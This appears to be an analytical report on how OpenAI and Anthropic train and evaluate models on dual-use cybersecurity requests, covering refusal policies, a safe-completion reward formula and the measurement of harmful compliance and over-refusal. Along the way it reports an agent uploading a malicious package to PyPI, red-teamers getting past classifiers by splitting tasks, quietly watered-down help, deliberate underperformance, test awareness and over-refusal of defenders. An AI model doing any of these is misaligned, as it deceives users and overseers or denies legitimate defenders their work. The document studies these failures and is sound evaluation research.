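The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can't override the highest rules, so claiming permission doesn't allow anything those rules forbid. The user's circumstances count for more under lower-ranked rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend. The article also describes harm minimisation as respecting firm boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Under the 2025 version, the model should do nothing by default if two of the highest rules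 conflict.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally prefers "good values and judgment over strict rules". Claude can rarely verify who is writing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a thousand would misuse the answer, but it can grant requests that could do little damage even if most senders have bad motives. A stated reason can change how Claude should respond, though Claude should remember that people sometimes pose as professionals.

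By this test, an agent should probably decline to write a tool that works against every customer of a product, even if most people who ask are legitimate. It should almost certainly explain how such products work.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an account of character, and thinks the October update widened the contrast. Firm rules are easier for users to predict and for outsiders to check, but judgement works better when a job changes halfway through. The two companies' products still differ less than their documents, because Anthropic surrounds a model trained to use judgement with classifiers that apply fairly rigid categories.

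Two additions to the Model Spec apply directly to agents. One requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation. A model that followed this rule would not have uploaded a malicious package to PyPI on the assumption that the internet was simulated. The other bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which would rule out handing the forbidden part of an evasion tool to a second agent.

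### Responses between refusal and full help

Both companies want their models to have options besides building the tool and ending the conversation. Mowshowitz says the new Model Spec has the model ask for clarification when it needs to, or offer a safer alternative. A model asked to build an attack on a defensive system has at least five such options.

| Response | Works well when | Falls short when |
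|---|---|---|
| Ask who owns the systems and what the test should establish | The answer would change the work | The task is too dangerous whatever the user answers |
| Test with known samples | The user wants to know whether a product is working | The client faces attackers who write their own malware |
| Write the detection rule or test harness, but no new evasion code | The user runs or maintains the defence | The user already has both and lacks new attacks to try |
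| Explain a technique without writing or running it | The user has to understand an alert or a report | The user has to demonstrate the weakness to a sceptical client |
| Refer the user to verified access | The work is legitimate but too risky for an unknown account | The user works alone or needs an answer today |

The harness could help an attacker, because it tests programs against a security product and records the verdicts, as the Russian espionage group's agents did. It lacks only the step of changing the program. An agent can limit the harness to a fixed list of samples and leave out any step that alters a file and resubmits it. A competent programmer could add that step in an afternoon, so the restriction won't stop a determined attacker, but it keeps the agent from doing the repetitive work of evasion.

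An agent that refers a freelance tester to the application form for Anthropic's programme should mention that individuals can get only Defense Access, which probably doesn't cover evasion work. Otherwise the tester may wait two days and still not get the access they need.

### A test of an endpoint product

Suppose an administrator at a company with 400 staff tells a coding agent that the company has just installed an endpoint product. To see whether the product works, the administrator asks for a program it won't detect. The account has no verified access.

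The agent first asks who owns the machines, whether one of them is isolated from the network and what the company needs to find out. It asks about the purpose because the request doesn't fit the stated aim. Checking that the security product works requires something it should detect, whereas a program designed to go unnoticed would show that the product can fail, which is true of every such product.

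The administrator replies that the insurer wants evidence that the product is switched on and that its alerts reach the engineer on call. The agent says that it won't write a program that evades detection and that this test doesn't require one. It writes a script that places the standard harmless test file on a laptop, waits for the product to react and records when the engineer gets the alert. It offers to run the script itself, because the file can't hurt anyone even if the administrator's story is false.

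The administrator also has some archived malware. The agent explains how to set up an isolated machine and what to record, but leaves the administrator to run the malware, because a mistake could release it and the agent can't see how the network is wired.

The product catches the test file but misses one of the archived samples, so the administrator asks for a rule that would detect that sample. The agent writes the rule and drafts a report to the vendor, since both make the sample less useful to attackers.

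Then the administrator asks the agent to keep altering the sample until the new rule fails. The agent declines because, although the administrator may only be curious, it would now be searching for a program that escapes detection. It explains in general terms why a rule based on one sample is often fragile, and suggests that a vetted red team could test the rule properly. It also points out that the completed tests cover only known threats, so the insurer shouldn't treat them as proof of protection against new malware.

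The agent can give any of these replies without knowing whether the administrator is telling the truth, because an attacker with a false story would gain only a script for a harmless file, some standard advice on isolation and a detection rule.

The same replies would be nearly useless to a red team leader whose client expects skilled intruders, because that person already knows about test files. The agent should say briefly that it can't build the tool on this account, name the tier that might allow it, and help with the remaining work, such as the test plan or the final report.

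### Saying openly what is missing

An agent that has decided not to build a working evasion tool could instead write one that it expects the security product to catch, and present it as its best work. If the user is a criminal, this would waste some of their time. If the user is a tester, it would do much more damage than an ordinary refusal. The tester would see the product catch the program and report that the product can stop new malware, and the client would cancel an upgrade it needed.

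Quiet sabotage also makes all of an agent's security work harder to trust. When a test finds nothing, the tester can't be sure whether the defence worked or the agent deliberately weakened the attack. Developers also can't learn about over-refusal from complaints, because users don't complain about refusals they haven't noticed.

The published rules mostly agree that a model should say when it is giving only partial help. Anthropic's constitution treats passing off a deliberately watered-down result as a full effort as a form of dishonesty. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to say explicitly when they can't fulfil an instruction and then to attempt the rest. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a new section from August called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

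The best argument for concealing an omission is that an attacker can use a precise description of what was left out to work out what to look for. An agent can usually avoid this by describing the omission in general terms, such as "The harness runs your existing samples and does not create new ones." The constitution also lets Claude decline without always giving its reasons. An agent that strongly suspects a crime can stop, and doesn't need to pretend to keep helping.

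The rule should also cover the other safeguards. When a classifier suspects malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply. If those instructions make the work more cautious without the user knowing, the user is in much the same position as the misled tester. Telling the user that a safeguard has limited the answer would be enough.

### How a rule becomes behaviour

Writing a rule down doesn't make a model follow it. Developers turn written policy into behaviour through training, and the sequence is roughly this:

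1. **The written policy.** Staff turn a broad principle into a rule that a grader can apply. A ban on cyber weapons might become a ban on altering code so that a security product misses it, with permission to replay known samples and write detection rules.
2. **Example requests.** People and models write large numbers of requests. The useful ones come in close pairs, such as a request to explain why a product missed a sample and a request to make the product miss it.
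3. **Graded responses.** The model answers the requests, and a grader, often another model with the policy in front of it, scores the answers. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate the good ones.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces new answers and receives a score for each. Training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. **Recalibration.** The developer gathers legitimate requests that the model refused, adds corrected answers and trains again. It then has to repeat the harmful requests, because a change that frees defenders may also free attackers.

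The model learns what the graders reward, which may differ from what the policy's writers intended. If graders mark down any answer containing words such as "payload", the model will learn to avoid those words and will refuse people who use them. Something like this could have contributed to the refusals that student defenders received, though the study of those students can't confirm it.

Easy examples are another weakness. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. A model trained on similar examples would get plenty of practice at refusing people who say they are criminals, but very little at noticing when a request is no longer a product check.

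Recalibration depends on which complaints a developer believes, since attackers can also report refusals as wrongful and probably do. Reports from vetted members are better evidence, but those members mostly work at established organisations, so a model retrained on their reports may still serve students and small firms badly.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers using written principles, and AI feedback replaced much of the human grading. In 2024, OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach its o1 and o3 models to reason about the written policy before answering. Anthropic still trains directly on its principles. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses these principles, now a constitution of about 20,000 words, in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

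### OpenAI's safe-completion method

Deliberative alignment taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of that choice with a request to o3 for the technical details of setting off a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered completely when the request was worded like an engineering problem but flatly refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although the information requested was the same.

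Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT-5's training around the safety of the answer. They also rewrote the policy on wrongdoing, which had depended on whether the user seemed to want instructions for something harmful. The new policy depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example by giving procedures or helping with troubleshooting. It allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable guide. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should withhold even information it would otherwise give.

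This resembles the proposal to judge requests by content, though it keeps an exception for open malice. It also lets the model choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a short reason and some alternatives.

In the supervised stage, OpenAI shows a model a request with the relevant policy and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the requests and trains a new model on the remaining examples, so the new model has to learn to recall the policy.

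The reinforcement stage uses two scores, each between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Safety is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor ones. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing the task, or indirect, by offering relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Invented scores for the request for an undetected program show how this works:

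| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working evasion tool | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-line refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A harness for known samples, with the omission stated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| The same harness with specific hints about evasion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, a dangerous answer earns nothing, however useful it is. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the evasion tool would have scored almost as much as the one-line refusal. Multiplication also makes a bare refusal a poor choice when a better answer is available.

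The formula can still favor a slightly less safe answer if it is more helpful. If the grader had given the hints a safety score of 0.8, that answer would have earned 0.72, more than the fully safe one. The method therefore relies on a grader that can distinguish trivial hints from valuable ones, which for evasion may take an expert.

The graders also saw only the request and the final response, which suits a chatbot. But a coding agent could do something harmful before writing a harmless-looking summary, so training one this way would require scoring its actions as well.

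### Results on dual-use prompts

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. They trained the first pair to differ only in the safety method. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each, and a reasoning model graded the answers. More than half of the prompts came from a category for illicit behaviour, which included cybersecurity.

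GPT-5 Thinking answered dual-use prompts safely 9 percentage points more often than o3. The controlled pair also showed an improvement, which is better evidence that the method itself helped. People who reviewed answers to 2,000 prompts from the same pool, without seeing OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions about the models overall.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
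| Controlled pair: answers people rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: judged the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answers people rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful | 32% | 56% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: unsafe biology answers with moderate or high potential harm | 42.7% | 14.7% |

The last row may matter most for misuse. Safe completion still produced some unsafe answers, but they tended to be vaguer and less dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues think the added failures were mostly minor.

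The results are less encouraging for defenders than the overall figures. In the controlled comparison, automated helpfulness scores rose only slightly on dual-use prompts, the kind that security professionals send. On malicious prompts, they rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal scored 1 and general safety advice scored 2, so a model could gain a point by adding such advice to its refusals.

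Some legitimate users must also have lost out, because models often become safer on dual-use requests by leaving out detail they used to provide. An honest tester who once got a complete answer now gets an overview. Yuan and colleagues didn't report separate results for cybersecurity or for known defenders, so their data can't show whether testers gained more from fewer refusals than they lost from less detailed answers.

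Later researchers have tried to improve refusals without changing which requests are refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, so that the refusal comes with an explanation and constructive alternatives. Such a refusal would have been more pleasant for Hugging Face's investigators than an error message, but they would still have lacked the log analysis.

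### Removing the knowledge

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning how to carry out cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training. SC Media reports that OpenAI chose not to restrict its models' knowledge and relies on training, monitoring and red-teaming to limit misuse.

Leaving material out of training may achieve less than a developer hopes, because a model that can program well and reason about systems might work out much of what that material would have taught it.

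The case for keeping attack knowledge out of training data is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train its refusals away. There is no account to suspend, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. Adding knowledge the model never learned is harder than removing refusals, although an attacker could give the model documents to read or train it on the missing material.

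Defenders lose some help under either approach. Trained restraint leaves the knowledge in the model, so the developer can still give vetted people access to it, as OpenAI does with its specialised cyber models. Defenders who haven't been vetted go without that help. Removing the knowledge takes the same help from a vendor's engineer as from a criminal, and vetting can't restore it.

It is also hard to separate training material that helps attackers from material that helps defenders. The same description of how malware hides can teach an attacker to conceal it and an investigator to find it. A model trained without such descriptions could become worse at reading logs or writing detection rules. If developers remove too much of this material from open-weight models, they will hurt defenders who, like Hugging Face, turn to those models when commercial ones refuse to help.

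## How to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal together

A developer that retrains a model to stop refusing defenders has to check that the model hasn't also started helping attackers. The test needs both harmful and legitimate requests, because an agent could get a perfect score on harmful requests alone by refusing everything, or on legitimate requests alone by refusing nothing.

A single refusal rate for the whole test doesn't help either. If half the requests are harmful, an agent that refuses 50% of all requests could be right every time or deciding at random.

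### Two rates instead of one

The usual solution is to score each half separately:

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests the agent helped with ÷ all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = legitimate requests the agent declined or blocked ÷ all legitimate requests

Some invented results show why the two rates shouldn't be merged into an average:

| Agent | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Average error |
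|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Agent A | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Agent B | 20% | 4% | 12% |

A and B have the same average, but A refuses five times as many defenders and B helps five times as many attackers. The average also weights harmful and legitimate requests as if they were equally common. If only 1% of requests are malicious, choosing A over B means refusing 99 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious request refused.

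Researchers still merge the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a combined "wrong rate" for XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. A model that refused everything would be wrong 56% of the time, and one that complied with everything would be wrong 44% of the time, only because the collection has more harmless prompts. The formula also counts partial refusal of a harmless prompt as a mistake, but on harmful prompts it counts only full compliance, so a model that wrote half of an evasion tool would get no penalty.

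Publishing both rates also helps to distinguish better judgement from greater caution. An agent has become better at telling attackers from defenders if one rate falls and the other doesn't rise. A and B could be the same agent with its classifier set to different thresholds. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more, which could just mean that it is more cautious. Developers could help show whether an agent's judgement has improved by reporting both rates at several thresholds.

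### From CyberSecEval 2 to the system cards

*CyberSecEval 2* (2024) proposed a false refusal rate for cybersecurity. It added borderline prompts, which look malicious but are harmless, to an existing set of requests for help with attacks. Several models refused fewer than 15% of the borderline prompts, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. If it had been tested only on the attack requests, its caution might have looked like a strength.

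Many tests still measured only harmful compliance or only over-refusal. Campbell and colleagues point out that HarmBench measured harmful compliance and OR-Bench measured over-refusal, while FORTRESS, from 2025, measured both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks. Their study of student defenders measures only over-refusal, because none of the requests came from an attacker.

Anthropic reports both rates for coding agents in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The test gives a model the standard Claude Code tools, 61 malicious requests that it should refuse and 61 dual-use or benign requests that it should help with. The malicious requests include creating malware and writing code for denial-of-service attacks. The permitted ones include running network reconnaissance tools and analysing the results of a penetration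 test. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the classifiers that screen traffic in production. Restated as error rates, the results are:

| Model | Malicious requests not refused | Dual-use and benign requests not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| Opus 5 | 16.4% | 0.3% |

Opus 5 made the fewest mistakes on permitted requests and the most on malicious ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, also helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model the company evaluated and refused malicious ones least often.

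These differences depend on very few requests, since running the same request ten times gives little evidence of how the model would handle a different one. Mythos 5.1 would have scored 1.6% if it had failed one permitted request every time and completed the other 60.

The averages also don't show how many different malicious requests a persistent attacker could get help with. Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 100 of its 610 malicious runs, which covered 61 requests ten times each. It may have helped with ten of the requests every time, or with all 61 once or twice. Someone willing to ask ten times would get help with ten tasks in the first case and all 61 in the second. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how many requests received help at least once. Anthropic also pools dual-use and benign requests, so the results don't show whether Sonnet 5 failed on borderline work or on plainly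 harmless work.

Other tests rank the same models differently. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in its automated behavioural audit. Opus 5 also refused 94% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, while the other three models refused 85% or 86%. But that test included no legitimate tasks, so it can't show whether Opus 5 would have refused those too.

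OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate on jailbreaks covers only harmful requests, and the completion rates for OpenAI's Daybreak tiers don't show which requests a model should have refused. Jones and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks, but those models are several generations old.

None of these figures is specific to evasion tools or attacks on classifiers. Anthropic's malware requests may include some evasion. Its separate test of Fable 5.1's classifiers should include evasion, since Anthropic prohibits it on Fable, but the company reports a single total for all categories. Agents did attack classifiers in *AutoAdvExBench* and *Claudini*, but those studies measured how well the attacks worked, not whether the agents should have agreed to build them. An agent could therefore do well on all the published measures and still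 handle evasion requests badly.

### What happens after a block

Fable 5.1 users interact with classifiers as well as the model. Anthropic says these classifiers score at the top of its scale for catching harmful cyber requests. To measure over-refusal, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

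Real sessions make good test material because they contain the untidy requests that defenders send. However, they leave out defenders who stopped using Claude after being blocked, and the result depends on what the language model classifies as defensive work.

The coding test and the classifier test also have different right answers. In the coding test, the model should help with dual-use requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, while in the classifier test, Fable 5.1 should block high-risk dual-use work by anyone without approval. The same refusal could therefore count as a mistake in one test and a success in the other.

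Another approach is to measure how much work a user loses. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with security. The safeguards may have interfered more often than the gap suggests, since Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can still complete some of them. Campbell and colleagues also want evaluations to measure both the refusal rate and the effect on a defender's work.

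The score for attacks should also depend on what the user ends up with, whichever model supplied it. paddo reports that every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A test that ended when the classifier blocked a request would have counted those attacks as prevented.

### Building a better test

Suppose researchers want to test how agents respond to a request for a program that a named endpoint product won't detect. They could keep the technical request the same and change only the setting:

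| Setting | Best answer | What a different answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified account, no explanation | Decline to write the program, offer tests with known samples | Harmful compliance, or refusal of the safe parts as well |
| The same account, with a sentence claiming permission | The same answer | A claim that costs nothing changes the agent's decision |
| Account verified for red-teaming, with a stated scope and end date | Write the program within those limits | Over-refusal |
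| The same verified account, with a list of victims in the workspace | Stop | Too much trust in the account |

Pairs like these show which facts the agent responds to. Some changes of setting should alter the answer and others should not, so a test needs both kinds. With enough repeated runs, researchers could also test whether claiming permission makes refusals more likely. The study of student defenders left this uncertain because it mostly compared different requests.

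Not everyone would agree with the best answers in the table. The researchers should get labels from several practitioners with different jobs, such as malware analysts, red-team leaders and engineers at security vendors, so that the labels don't reflect one profession's habits. If the practitioners disagree about a request, the researchers should report it separately, because a majority vote would make a disputed answer look like a plain mistake.

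The tasks should also take many steps, because small error rates add up over a long job. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of an honest tester's requests, and each block is independent, the tester has about a 40% chance of being blocked at least once in 50 requests. A test of single requests would show only the 1% rate and understate how often the classifier disrupts long jobs.

Attacks can also take many steps. In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacking model without safeguards can call the protected model up to 400 times. The attacker has a specific goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, in a sealed environment, and an automated check determines whether it succeeded. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5. A matching test with an honest user and an equally long task would show how much legitimate work the same safeguards interrupt.

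Tests should include attacks split across several requests, sessions and accounts. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic says the testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, but in ten of them they had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. In the other, the model had found and patched a vulnerability, which is also allowed. If researchers scored each request separately, they would mark all of these answers as correct, so they should also score what an attacker could assemble from the answers. Tests should include a class of students doing the same exercise, to check whether the monitoring mistakes them for one attacker.

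A developer needs separate results for each level of verified access, covering both attacks and legitimate work. Otherwise the developer could miss the problem OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost as unwilling to do advanced security work after a user had been approved as before.

Researchers should weight mistakes by severity. Suppose one agent helps attackers with ten basic network scans, while another builds two working evasion tools. By a simple count, the first agent looks five times worse. If an evasion tool counts 20 times as much as a scan, the first agent scores 10 and the second scores 40. Over-refusals also vary in severity. Blocking an investigator during a break-in does more harm than blocking a student's homework. The weights are a matter of judgement, so researchers should publish the unweighted counts too.

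A refusal rate also misses an agent that agrees to help and then deliberately does poor work. Researchers can catch some of this by testing the agent's work, for example by running a detection rule it wrote on samples it has never seen. If the work is poor, they still have to find out whether the agent was unwilling or unable to do better. Nvidia's Nemotron rarely refused the dummy-server tasks set by Jones and colleagues, but it scored 2% on a measure that multiplied its success rate by its willingness to help, mostly because it was a weak agent. Giving the same legitimate tasks to a version of the model without safeguards would help show whether poor work was deliberate.

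Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no deliberate underperformance. This is only moderately reassuring, because Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

### Disputed answers and unreliable judges

Developers sometimes change what an agent should refuse. Fable 5's safeguards blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code, but Anthropic allowed this work at every access level on Opus 5 in July, and then allowed it on Fable 5.1 in September. A block that was correct for Fable 5 would be an over-refusal for Fable 5.1, although the request is no safer. A developer's own test therefore mostly measures how well the model follows the developer's policy. Outside practitioners are better placed to judge whether that policy is good.

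Before running a test, developers should also decide what score would count as a failure. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asking what result would have crossed the company's risk threshold.

AI judges make large tests practical, but they can make many mistakes. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), three experts labelled 300 responses to malware requests. GPT-4o agreed with them 80% of the time, Llama 3.3 69% and GPT-4o-mini 67%. Newer judges are probably better, but even a modest error rate can badly distort the measurement of a low over-refusal rate. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, and a judge classifies 10% of refusals as help and 10% of helpful answers as refusals. The measured over-refusal rate would be 11.6%, and most of the counted refusals would actually be helpful answers. People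 need to check a sample of the judge's labels to estimate this error and correct for it.

Letting a model judge itself is also risky. In an Anthropic test of exploit-writing, each model decided whether its own exploits had used the intended vulnerability. If a model tends to favour its own work, that bias would distort a test of refusals in the same way.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might refuse more often because it expects a grader to read the answer, or help with an attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Replaying real requests makes a test harder to recognise, but researchers then have to protect the privacy of the people who sent them.

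Keeping a test set private makes it harder for developers to train on it, deliberately or by accident, and keeps its attack requests away from criminals. But outsiders then can't check whether the requests are fair or the labels sensible. An independent body could hold the full set, publish its scoring rules and let a few qualified critics inspect the requests.

Even good results soon go out of date. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions seven weeks after that. The tests change too, and Anthropic warns that an older model's scores can differ between system cards as a result. When it removed two tasks from its automated attacker test and added seven, it ran the new version on three earlier models as well as Fable 5.1 so that the results were comparable. Developers should also rerun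 their tests whenever they change a classifier, because that can immediately change both error rates even if the model stays the same.
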